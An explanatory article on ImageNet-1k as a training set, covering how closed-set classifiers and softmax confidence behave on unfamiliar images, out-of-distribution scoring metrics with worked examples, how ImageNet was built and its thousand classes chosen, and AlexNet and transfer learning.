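# ImageNet as a training set, and how its fixed list of labels shapes what classifiers do with unfamiliar images

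## What a classifier with a fixed list of labels does

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million photographs, sorted into over 20,000 categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. Most work in computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images, has used a smaller part of it called ImageNet-1k. This part has about 1.28 million training photographs, each with one label from a fixed list of 1,000, such as Samoyed, strawberry, violin or sea lion. An image classifier is a program that learns from labeled photographs like these to name what new ones show, and ImageNet-1k has been the usual training set for classifiers since 2012.

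A closed-set classifier must choose its answer from a list of labels that its builders fixed at training, called its label space, and that list has no entry for "none of these". *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier of handwritten digits, which will return one of the ten digits when it receives a letter. An ImageNet-1k classifier has 1,000 labels, but it can't answer "none of these" either. It therefore matters how often a picture of something off the list gets a confident label, and whether anyone can catch such labels afterwards or train a network that does not produce them.

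### One photograph, step by step

*ResNet*, a documentation page for the widely used neural network library PyTorch, uses a photograph of a dog as its example. PyTorch supplies the ResNets, a family of networks with 18 to 152 layers, already trained on ImageNet-1k.

The example code shrinks the picture and cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels out of the middle. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the photograph is now a list of 150,528 numbers. The code rescales these as the trained network requires and passes them in. Layer by layer, the network turns them into a much shorter list, the features. Training shapes the features so that they help to tell the thousand classes apart, and nobody decides in advance what each one stands for. The last layer multiplies the features by a table of weights to produce 1,000 raw numbers called logits, one for each class. A logit can be negative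 or positive and has no upper limit.

To turn logits into probabilities the code applies the softmax function. For a class c with logit z_c:

probability of c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_1000))

Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a picture. Softmax takes their exponentials, which are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by the total, 11.11, to give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one whatever the picture contains. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities, because only the gaps between logits affect the result. A picture with low logits for every class can therefore get the same probabilities as a picture with high ones.

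For the dog, CMKL University's *Deep Residual Network (ResNet)*, a tutorial that runs the same example, prints the output of the 18-layer network:

| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Samoyed | 0.885 |
| Arctic fox | 0.046 |
| White wolf | 0.044 |
| Pomeranian | 0.006 |
| Great Pyrenees | 0.005 |
| The other 995 labels together | 0.015 |

The classifier's answer is the label with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.885. In the table, Samoyed has about 19 times the probability of Arctic fox, so its logit was higher by about 3.

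"Confidence" is a slightly misleading word for this number, because the 0.885 for Samoyed is a share of a total divided among the thousand labels. It is the probability that the dog is a Samoyed only if the right answer is on the list and the network's probabilities match how often it is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this partly to the exponential in softmax, which turns small gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities.

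*Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) describes an even spread of probability as the ideal output for a novel image, but adds that it does not occur in practice. With 1,000 classes, each would get 0.001. Even if this were used to signal "none of these", taken literally it would mean that one of the thousand labels is right and each is equally likely.

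### Training and accuracy

The usual training procedure compares the probabilities with a target. For each training photograph the target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other 999, and the measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. With targets of this form it reduces to a single term:

loss = −ln(probability of the labelled class)

In the three-class example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct, 1.41 if the second is and 2.41 if the third is. For the dog photograph, with Samoyed as the label, it would be 0.12. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the photographs. Because the probabilities sum to one, the network can raise the probability of the labelled class only by lowering those of the others, so it learns to separate the thousand classes from each other. It isn't trained to separate them from anything else, because every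 training photograph has a label from the list.

One label per photograph also makes it awkward to mark the results. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the account of the annual contest behind ImageNet-1k, describe a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but has only the label "strawberry". An algorithm has no way to tell which of the two fruits the label names. The organisers therefore let each entry submit five labels per image and counted the image as correct if any of the five matched. The share of test images that pass is the top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is stricter and counts only the label with the highest confidence. (The organisers found that both measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 they used top-5 alone.)

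PyTorch lists a top-1 error of 30.24% and a top-5 error of 10.92% for the 18-layer ResNet, and 21.69% and 5.94% for the 152-layer version. These figures are useful for comparing networks, but they cover only test images with a label from the list, so even zero error on both measures would not show what a classifier does with images of things not on the list.

### Two kinds of unfamiliar image

An in-distribution image comes from the same source and the same classes as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image is unlike the training data, and it can differ in two distinct ways.

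ImageNet-1k has a class for sea lions, but a northern elephant seal is not a sea lion. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions the elephant seal's missing ears as one of the biological differences. If a photograph shows an elephant seal and nothing that belongs to one of the thousand classes, no label on the list is correct, and the photograph is an unknown-class image.

A pencil drawing of a sea lion is a shifted known-class image, because its correct label is on the list but it looks very little like the photographs that the network learned from. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of such pictures with 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes. If the classifier returns "sea lion" for both the elephant seal and the drawing, it is wrong about the seal and right about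 the drawing, but it may well report the same confidence for each.

Researchers call a change of classes "semantic shift" and a change of appearance "covariate shift". Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, show that the two are not always clearly distinct. A network trained only to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat is then a new class according to the label list, but an unusual animal according to the distinction the network learned.

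Researchers also disagree about how to treat the sea lion drawing. *COOkeD* (2025) counts it as in-distribution because the classifier ought to be able to label it, and reserves rejection for unknown classes. "Full-spectrum" tests, which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes, apply this rule by adding shifted images of known classes to the set that a method should accept. Yang and colleagues report that other researchers have argued for failure detection, which aims to accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, so whether the drawing should be accepted depends on the network. A method that rejects every drawing does well if drawings count as OOD and badly in a full-spectrum test, so a published detection rate means little unless the reader knows which images the test included.

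### Scores and thresholds

The simplest repair leaves the trained network alone and adds a check on its output. The check computes a number for each image, the OOD score. By the convention here, a higher score means a more familiar image (the name suggests the opposite, unfortunately). Someone then picks a threshold. Roady and colleagues write the result as one extra answer on top of the existing K classes:

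- if the score is at or above the threshold, return the label with the largest output;
- if the score is below the threshold, return answer K+1, which means "none of these".

A post-hoc detector is a score that works on a trained network without retraining it. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the most obvious one, the network's confidence.

With a low threshold, nearly every image passes the check, but a high one rejects many ordinary photographs along with the strange ones. Researchers usually choose the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, then measure the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images that also pass. That share is FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. "Positive" here means "accepted as in-distribution", so a false positive is an OOD image that the check wrongly accepts, and a lower FPR@95 is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution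 Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines the measure this way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition.

An invented list of scores shows the arithmetic. There are twenty in-distribution images and five unknown-class images, and the score is the confidence.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution (20) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.77, 0.73, 0.69, 0.64, 0.58, 0.51, 0.42, 0.30 |
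| Unknown-class (5) | 0.85, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |

To accept 95% of the first row, the check must accept nineteen of its twenty images, which puts the threshold at 0.42. Three of the five unknown-class images score at least that much (0.85, 0.60 and 0.45), so FPR@95 is 3/5, or 60%. Rejecting all three would take a threshold above 0.85, which would also reject half of the in-distribution images.

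Thresholds on real networks can be about as low as this one. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used confidence as the score, the 95% threshold was 38% for both a 50-layer ResNet and a Vision Transformer, a newer type of network. At that threshold, a photograph of an elephant seal that the network labels "sea lion" with 40% confidence passes as familiar.

FPR@95 depends on a single threshold, whereas AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. The curve plots the share of in-distribution images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD image, so chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. The invented list gives 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. The in-distribution image scores higher in 10 of the 20 pairs with the unknown-class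 image at 0.85, and in 16, 18, 19 and 20 of the pairs with the other four. That makes 83 pairs in total, so the AUROC is 83%, even though the check accepts three of the five unknown images at the FPR@95 threshold.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so a classifier's confidence can be misleading as a probability and still be useful for ranking images. For example, the digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but Hendrycks and Gimpel still measured an AUROC of 90% because real digits mostly scored even higher.

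Neither measure reflects how often unknown images turn up, which can matter more to a user than anything else. Suppose a check with an FPR@95 of 60% receives 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 unknown-class images. It accepts 950 of the in-distribution images and 600 of the unknown-class ones, so about 39% of the accepted images have a label that cannot be right. With only 100 unknown-class images, the figure falls to about 6%, even with the same network, score and threshold.

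## Building ImageNet, 2006–2012

In 2006, Fei-Fei Li, who had just become a professor of computer science, decided to build a dataset that mapped the world of objects, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a short news item from the University of Illinois. The datasets researchers then used for object recognition had at most a few hundred categories. Li wanted tens of thousands, and she needed a principled way to choose them.

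According to Princeton Engineering, Fei-Fei Li became a neighbour of Christiane Fellbaum at Princeton in 2007. Fellbaum had spent 20 years helping to build WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller had started. Li adopted WordNet's categories and named her own project, ImageNet, after it.

WordNet groups words into synsets, which are sets of synonyms for one concept. "German shepherd", "German police dog" and "Alsatian" share a synset, while a word with several meanings, such as "bank", has a separate synset for each. Every synset has a short definition and a link to the more general concept above it. The links from "husky" lead up through working dog, dog, canine, carnivore and placental to mammal. According to the ImageNet website, WordNet has more than 100,000 synsets, over 80,000 of them nouns. Li's team set out to find photographs for most of the noun synsets.

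ImageNet's categories come from a dictionary rather than from a study of what people photograph or what images a vision program is likely to be given. Some are hard to illustrate with a photograph. For example, a viewer would struggle to tell a picture of a "two-year-old horse" from one of a three-year-old.

### From a word to a folder of photographs

Deng, Dong and colleagues, in *ImageNet*, described the collection method in 2009. For each synset they first sent its synonyms to image search engines. A 2009 poster by the ImageNet project names Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team added more queries in two ways:

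- They appended a word from a parent synset if the same word appeared in the definition. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type", so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound".
- They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian with the help of the WordNets in those languages.

After the team removed duplicates, this produced an average of over 10,000 candidate pictures per synset, most of them wrong. In *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, the slides of a 2010 talk, Li reports that only 26% of the candidates for the average mammal synset showed the right animal. The figure ranged from 80% for bottlenose dolphins to 4% for walruses.

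People had to sort the images, and Li estimated in her slides that this would take about 19 years of nonstop work. She assumed 40,000 synsets with 10,000 candidate images each, three people checking every image, and a speed of two images per second, for a total of 600 million seconds. To avoid this, the team moved the job to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, in the summer of 2008. According to Li, they hired more than 25,000 workers there over 2008 and 2009.

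Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with the definition of one synset and a link to Wikipedia, and picked out the pictures that contained the object. Deng and colleagues wanted variety, so the instructions encouraged workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden, there were several objects or the scene was cluttered. Some workers didn't read the definitions, which caused trouble with synsets such as "keyboard" in the sense of a board with hooks for hanging keys. The team responded with a short quiz on the definition.

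### How many votes a picture needed

Workers made mistakes and also disagreed honestly, particularly about narrow categories. Most people can recognise a cat, but far fewer can recognise a Burmese cat. A fixed number of votes would have been wasteful for the first and unreliable for the second, so Deng and colleagues let the number vary:

1. They took a random sample of a synset's candidates and had at least ten workers vote on each picture.
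2. From these votes they built a table for the synset, which gives the probability that a picture is good after any combination of yes and no votes.
3. For each remaining candidate they kept collecting votes until the probability in the table reached a preset threshold.

Their published example compares the two cat synsets:

| Votes | Probability that it shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
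|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

If the threshold for accepting a picture is 0.95, a cat picture passes after two yes votes in a row, but a Burmese cat picture still falls short after three. After a single no vote, there is still a 23% chance that the picture shows a Burmese cat, compared with 7% for a cat.

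The ImageNet poster turns disagreement into a number. If a share f of the workers vote yes, the disagreement is

d = −(f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f))

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split evenly. A picture with eight yes votes out of ten gets 0.72. When the project averaged this over whole synsets, the synsets with the least disagreement tended to be at what psychologists call the basic level, the level of everyday words such as "bird", with more disagreement about both broader and narrower categories.

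For some synsets the workers never reached a majority on any picture, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that the concept is hard to illustrate. About 20% of the synsets in the 2009 version had very few images, either for this reason or because few were available on the web.

To check the result, the team sampled 80 synsets at every depth of the mammal and vehicle branches and asked an independent group to verify the pictures. On average, 99.7% were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images from the contest by hand and found 5 errors, which is the same rate. Both figures measure precision, the share of pictures under a label that show the thing named. A picture counts as correct even if another label would fit it better or if it also shows something else, and later audits that checked for these cases found many more problems.

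The database grew quickly once the workers had started:

| Date | Images | Synsets |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2008 | 3 million | over 6,000 |
| 2009, as published | 3.2 million | 5,247 |
| April 2010 | 11 million | over 15,000 |
| August 2014 | 14,197,122 | 21,841 |

The count published in 2009 covers twelve branches of WordNet, including mammals, vehicles, furniture and fruit. This may be why it has fewer synsets than the count in Li's slides for the previous December. Deng and colleagues hoped to collect about 50 million images in roughly 50,000 synsets within two years. ImageNet never grew that large, but its average of 650 images per synset met the plan.

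### Choosing the thousand classes

In 2010 Li and her colleagues started a contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. It needed a fixed list of categories, even though the database was still growing. The first edition had 1,000 classes and ran alongside PASCAL VOC, an established European contest with 20. The ImageNet team announced it as a complement to PASCAL VOC.

Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers chose the thousand classes by drawing synsets at random from those available, then removing by hand any that seemed too obscure. No class could be an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy. If "dog" and "Samoyed" were both on the list, a photograph of a Samoyed would have two correct answers, and with only one label per photograph, one of them would count as wrong.

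Under the rule, a class can still have narrower synsets below it in ImageNet, which the contest ignores. But if the list contains a breed of dog, it can't also contain "dog". A photograph of a mongrel, or of a breed that isn't on the list, is then an unknown-class image, even though it plainly shows a dog. The rule covers only the hierarchy, so two classes can still look alike or appear together in one picture.

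The list changed twice:

- In 2011 the organisers introduced a second task, in which programs had to mark where the object was. They replaced 321 synsets, partly to get rid of categories such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline.
- In 2012 they exchanged 90 synsets for dog breeds, to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. This brought the number of breeds to 120.

The list has not changed since 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues count 639 synsets that were in all five contests from 2010 to 2014. The 2011 change had left 679 of the original thousand, so the dog breeds added in 2012 replaced 40 of those, along with 50 synsets that had been on the list for only a year. Nearly one class in eight is now a breed of dog, which makes the list a rather odd sample of the visual world. The organisers wanted a varied and difficult contest, and they had no reason to ask whether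 the list would cover the images a classifier might be given elsewhere.

The contest's training images came directly from ImageNet. The organisers collected new photographs with the same procedure and divided them at random into validation images, which entrants use to tune their programs, and test images, which decide the ranking.

| Contest | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,261,406 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
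| 2011 | 1,229,413 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 2012–2014 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

In the final version, each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, 50 validation images and 100 test images. The organisers promised in the rules for the first contest (ImageNet, 2010) to remove any duplicates between the training images and the validation and test images. From 2011 they also kept the test labels secret.

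These precautions made the contest fair, but they also made the test images as similar to the training images as new photographs can be. Both sets came from the same kinds of search and passed the same vote. A photograph could enter the test set only if workers had confirmed that it showed one of the thousand classes, so entrants were never tested on pictures of anything else.

### One proposed label per photograph

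Workers judged whether each picture showed one particular thing, which the search query had already determined. They were never asked what was in the picture. A label in ImageNet-1k therefore records the query that found the photograph and the workers' vote that the photograph matched it.

The picture of a strawberry and an apple is labeled "strawberry" because it turned up in the search for strawberries. The team removed duplicates only within each synset, so in principle the same photograph could also have turned up under apples and been labeled "apple". The workers would have been right to approve both labels. The instruction to accept cluttered scenes made such pictures more common.

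ImageNet had good reason to propose labels to workers instead of asking for them. The ESP game, an earlier project, showed a picture to two players who typed words independently and scored when their words matched. It labelled millions of images, but Deng and colleagues point out that players in a hurry type basic-level words, such as "bird" instead of "sparrow", and ambiguous ones, such as "bank". Workers who only have to confirm that an image matches a definition can fill a category whose name they would never have thought of.

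A worker's confirmation that an image contains a strawberry doesn't show whether it also contains an apple. Yet the usual training target is 0 for every class except the labelled one. If "apple" were among the thousand classes, the network would be penalised for giving it any probability, even with an apple in plain view. The target treats the other 999 classes as absent, although no worker said they were.

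The organisers knew that one label was not the whole truth, and the top-5 rule was their allowance for it. The formula in the ImageNet rules of 2010 even provides for several true labels per image:

error = (1/n) × Σₖ minⱼ d(lⱼ, gₖ)

Here g₁ to gₙ are the true labels, l₁ to l₅ are the program's answers, and d is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For each true label, the formula takes the smallest d among the five answers, then averages these values over the true labels. The 2010 contest used only n = 1, which reduces the formula to the top-5 rule. The 2012 ImageNet rules repeat the formula.

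The five-answer rule was a crude remedy for missing labels. It allowed five answers even when a photograph showed a single object, so a program could also be marked correct when it failed to distinguish between five similar terriers. Nobody checked whether the other four answers were in the picture. Entrants lost nothing by giving all five answers, and a program that gave none would always be wrong, because every test image had a label from the fixed list. The scoring therefore gave entrants no reason to build a program that could decline to answer.

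(For the first two years the organisers also computed a hierarchical error, in which d grows with the distance between two classes in WordNet, so that mistaking one dog breed for another costs less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. It ranked the entries in the same order as top-5, so they dropped it too.)

### Datasets with room for "none"

Two of the best-known datasets of the time allowed for images that belonged to none of their object categories. Caltech-101, which Li had helped to compile in 2003, has 9,146 images in 101 object categories, plus a background category for other pictures. A classifier trained with that extra category can put an unfamiliar picture there. How well this works depends on what the category contains, since a few hundred assorted pictures are a small sample of everything that isn't one of the 101 objects. Caltech-101 was also an easy test. Everingham,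 Van Gool and colleagues note in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that each image has only one object, with little clutter, and that the compilers had aligned the images by hand.

PASCAL VOC dropped the single choice altogether. Its photographs came from Flickr and often showed several of its 20 classes at once, so Everingham and colleagues rejected what they call "forced choice", in which a program must pick the one class an image contains. They ran a separate test for each class instead, with questions such as "is there a car in the image?", and entrants could take on all 20 classes or only some. For each class they chose, their program gave every photograph a confidence value, and the values for different classes did not have to sum to a fixed total. A photograph of a rider could get high values for both "person" and "horse". A photograph showing none of the 20 classes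 could get low values for all of them, whereas softmax values always sum to one.

The organisers scored each class separately. For sheep, they ranked all the test photographs by the program's confidence that a sheep was present, then measured how many of those near the top contained one. In the 2007 contest, only 97 of the 4,952 test photographs contained a sheep, so in about 98% of them a program had to recognise that there was no sheep.

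Even so, PASCAL VOC did not test whether programs could recognise that a photograph showed none of its 20 classes. The annotators looked at 44,269 photographs and kept 9,963, and one reason for discarding a photograph was that it showed none of the classes. Programs often had to report that a photograph contained no sheep, for example, but it always contained something else from the list. The format would have allowed photographs that showed only unlisted things, but the organisers didn't include any.

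Separate questions are fair only if the answers are complete. If an annotator overlooks a sheep in the background, a program that correctly finds it is penalised. To prevent this, Everingham and colleagues brought all their annotators together at the University of Leeds for what they call an annotation "party". The annotators followed written guidelines while organisers watched, and an organiser then checked every annotation and looked for missed objects. This worked well for about 10,000 photographs and 20 classes, but it would have been impractical for a million photographs and 1,000 classes.

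Russakovsky and colleagues put a figure on the difference. In 2013 they added a task to their own contest in which programs had to find every object from a list of 200 classes. Asking about each of the 200 classes in each of 60,000 validation and test images takes 12 million questions. The main contest had needed one question for each of its 150,000 validation and test images, so the new task would have taken 80 times the effort for fewer than half as many images. By the same arithmetic, asking about all 1,000 classes in the 150,000 images of the main contest would have taken 150 million questions. (These counts leave out repeated votes, which multiply both sides.)

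The single-label design also let the team work on each synset separately. To add walruses to ImageNet, they only had to search for pictures of walruses and check the results. Complete annotation would have required them to check the millions of pictures already in the database for walruses too. Scoring was also simpler, because each image had only one label to compare with a program's answers.

A reliable "none of these" category would have required expensive annotation. The voting left the team with many rejected pictures, but a picture rejected for "whippet" might show a greyhound, so it could not serve as an example of "none of these" until someone had ruled out the other 999 classes. For the 200-class task, the organisers took rejected pictures, such as candidates for "animal" that showed no animal, and checked by hand that they contained none of the target objects. These pictures made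 up about a quarter of that task's training set.

They also made it cheaper to annotate pictures completely by asking general questions first. If a worker answers no to "is there an animal in the image?", nobody needs to ask about cats, dogs or any other animal. Writing unambiguous questions took them surprisingly long, and by 2014 they had added 60,658 completely annotated training images for the 200 classes. ImageNet-1k had 1,281,167 training images for 1,000 classes, with one label per image. Entrants used this larger set in 2012, when a neural network later known as AlexNet won the contest.

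## How ImageNet became the standard training set, 2012–2026

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 contest under the team name SuperVision. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In a new prologue to the 2017 reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they recall that most researchers had believed people must design a vision system by hand. They say the field switched to neural networks within a year or two.

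### AlexNet and its rivals

The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, used the established method of training simple classifiers on hand-designed descriptors such as SIFT, which summarises the directions of the edges around a point in the picture. A team from Oxford and a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA scored 27.0% and 27.1% with similar methods (ImageNet, 2012). The three best conventional teams were within a percentage point of one another, which suggests that their approach had little room left to improve.

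AlexNet worked directly from the pixels. It has eight layers of adjustable weights, and the first five are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter matches at each position. The filters begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Many of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer ended up responding to edges at a particular angle or to blobs of colour.

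A convolutional layer applies the same filters across the whole image, so it needs few weights. AlexNet's last three layers are fully connected, meaning that every input affects every output, and they hold at least 95% of the network's 60 million parameters. The second-to-last layer produces 4,096 features, which the output layer turns into 1,000 logits. The convolutional layers matter more than their size suggests. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle ones, top-1 accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

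The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also been trained on images from outside the contest.

| System | Top-5 error, 2012 |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| One network, trained first on all of ImageNet | 16.6% |
| Seven networks, two of them trained first on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |
| Runner-up (ISI) | 26.2% |

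Using only the supplied images, the Toronto team had an error of 16.4%, still 9.8 points ahead. ImageNet (2013) found that AlexNet beat ISI on nearly all categories.

### Why the number of images mattered

A network with 60 million parameters can overfit, meaning that it memorises its training photographs instead of learning anything that carries over to new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues gauge this risk roughly by counting bits of information. Each training photograph puts about 10 bits of constraint on the network, because picking one label out of 1,000 takes that much information (log₂ 1000 ≈ 9.97). The 1.28 million photographs together supply about 12.8 million bits, or about a fifth of a bit per parameter.

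By the same count, the 9,146 photographs of Caltech-101 would supply about 61,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per parameter. The calculation is crude because it ignores everything about an image except its label, but it helps explain why nobody had had much success training large networks on small datasets.

Even ImageNet-1k was too small to train AlexNet without measures against overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224-by-224 crops and their mirror images, which gave up to 2,048 similar versions of each photograph. They report that without these extra versions, the network overfitted so badly that they would have had to use a much smaller one. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off half of the features in certain layers at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

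None of this is a direct test of dataset size, because the team did not report training the same network on fewer images. Hardware and methods had also changed. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two graphics cards, and the team wrote that its size was limited mainly by memory and by how long they were willing to wait. It also used a simple function, max(0, x), between layers, which let networks of this kind train several times faster than the older choices. In 2017, the three nevertheless named the dataset as the essential missing ingredient. That is plausible, since they had to work to reduce overfitting even with 1.28 million images.

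### The contest until 2017

The organisers' slides for the last contest, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), list the number of entries and the winning classification error for each year. The 2012 error appears to be that of the entry trained only on the supplied images.

| Year | Entries | Winning top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 28% |
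| 2011 | 15 | 26% |
| 2012 | 29 | 16% |
| 2013 | 81 | 12% |
| 2014 | 123 | 7% |
| 2015 | 157 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 172 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 115 | 2.3% |

The 2015 winner was a group of ResNets. For comparison, Russakovsky and colleagues had measured a top-5 error of 5.1% for the better of two people who practised the task. This comparison slightly favours the networks, because a person must first learn a thousand names, including 120 dog breeds.

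By 2016 the best teams in the ImageNet contest were nearly tied. In that year's results, the top three had error rates of 2.99%, 3.03% and 3.04%, a difference of 51 images between first and third place in a test set of 100,000. The organisers had earlier checked their own labels by hand and found about 0.3% of them wrong, which would be about 300 images in a test set of this size.

ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), the page for a workshop that July, announced that the contests were ending. The website Kaggle took over as host, according to ImageNet (2017). The 50,000 validation images and their labels were already public, so researchers continued to report accuracy on them without a contest.

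### Removing the thousand labels and keeping the rest

ImageNet-1k became the usual starting point for people who study birds, street scenes or satellite pictures because they could reuse a network that somebody else had already trained on it. A contest alone would not have led them to adopt it.

In the 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues took test photographs and found the training photographs whose 4,096 features were most similar. The matches for a dog or an elephant showed the same kind of animal in a variety of poses, even though the pixels were quite different. This already suggested that the features might be useful for labels other than the original thousand.

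The procedure, called transfer learning, is short:

1. Take a network trained on ImageNet-1k and delete its output layer. In AlexNet this is a table of 4,096 × 1,000 weights, about 4.1 million of the 60 million parameters.
2. Run the photographs of the new task through what remains, which gives 4,096 features for each.
3. Fit a new output layer that turns the features into logits for the new classes. For 20 classes it has about 82,000 weights.

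A few thousand labelled photographs can be enough to fit 82,000 weights, but they are far too few to fit 60 million from a random start. Training only the output layer while keeping the old weights frozen produces a linear probe. Fine-tuning continues training through the whole network, usually in small steps to avoid undoing the earlier training.

In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues took features from a frozen copy of AlexNet. With 30 training photographs per class, a classifier using these features reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method they cite. The gain is modest, but the network had learned its features from ImageNet, while the earlier method was designed for datasets like Caltech-101.

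Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues pushed the idea further in *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014). They used one trained network as a source of features for a whole series of tasks and fitted only simple classifiers on top. On the PASCAL VOC photographs of 2007 they scored 77.2%, against 71.1% for the best earlier system in their comparison. (The measure is mean average precision, PASCAL VOC's ranking score averaged over its classes.)

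Pretraining on ImageNet greatly improved object detection, which is harder than labeling a whole picture. R-CNN, which Girshick, Donahue and colleagues introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), proposes about 2,000 regions per photograph and runs each one through a network pretrained on ImageNet-1k. It scored 53.7% on PASCAL VOC 2010, compared with 35.1% for a system that used the same kind of region proposals but hand-designed features. Much of the gain came from fine-tuning, which raised the score on the 2007 photographs from 44.7% to 54.2%.

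R-CNN also departed from the closed list by adding a "background" entry to its new output layer during fine-tuning, alongside the 20 PASCAL VOC classes. A detector needs this entry because most of the 2,000 regions contain no listed object. The background examples required no extra labeling, because the PASCAL VOC annotators had marked every object from the list and any region away from the marked objects could serve. But those examples showed only what surrounded the listed objects, such as people, sheep and cars, in PASCAL VOC photographs.

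### What makes the features transfer

By 2016 pretraining on ImageNet-1k was routine, but nobody had shown which of its properties mattered. Huh, Agrawal and Efros, in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), pretrained AlexNet on altered versions of the dataset and then fine-tuned each network on other tasks. For object detection on PASCAL VOC they found:

- Halving the training images, from about 1,000 per class to 500, lowered the score by 1.5 points. Accuracy on ImageNet-1k itself fell by much more.
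- Training on 127 broad classes instead of 1,000 narrow ones lowered it by 2.8 points.
- Leaving out every class related to the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, which left 771, made almost no difference.

The third result is the most surprising, because it means that a network can learn features useful for finding sheep from a training set with the sheep removed. Together, the experiments suggest that a classifier's features don't depend much on the particular thousand labels and can be much more general than those labels.

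These results come from AlexNet, which was already an old design, and a better network might benefit more from additional images or finer labels. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) compared 16 networks on 12 other classification datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning. This gave researchers a good reason to keep trying to improve ImageNet accuracy, since a network that scored better there was usually a better starting point for other tasks.

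The 0.99 correlation had two exceptions. Some common training tricks raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks, so the correlation holds only among networks trained in a comparable way. Pretraining also hardly helped, compared with starting from random weights, on two small datasets of car models and aircraft. Features that separate a thousand everyday categories apparently do little to help distinguish one version of an airliner from another.

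*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) challenged the practice more directly. It tested object detection on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with about 118,000 training photographs. A network with random starting weights did worse than a pretrained one on the usual schedule of 24 passes through COCO, but caught up after about 72. It also caught up when trained on only a tenth of the photographs.

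With only 1,000 photographs to train on, the network that started from scratch scored 3.5 on COCO's version of average precision, where 100 is perfect, while the network pretrained on ImageNet scored 9.9. So pretraining mostly saves time when a task has plenty of labelled images, but when a task has very few, it can supply knowledge that those images don't.

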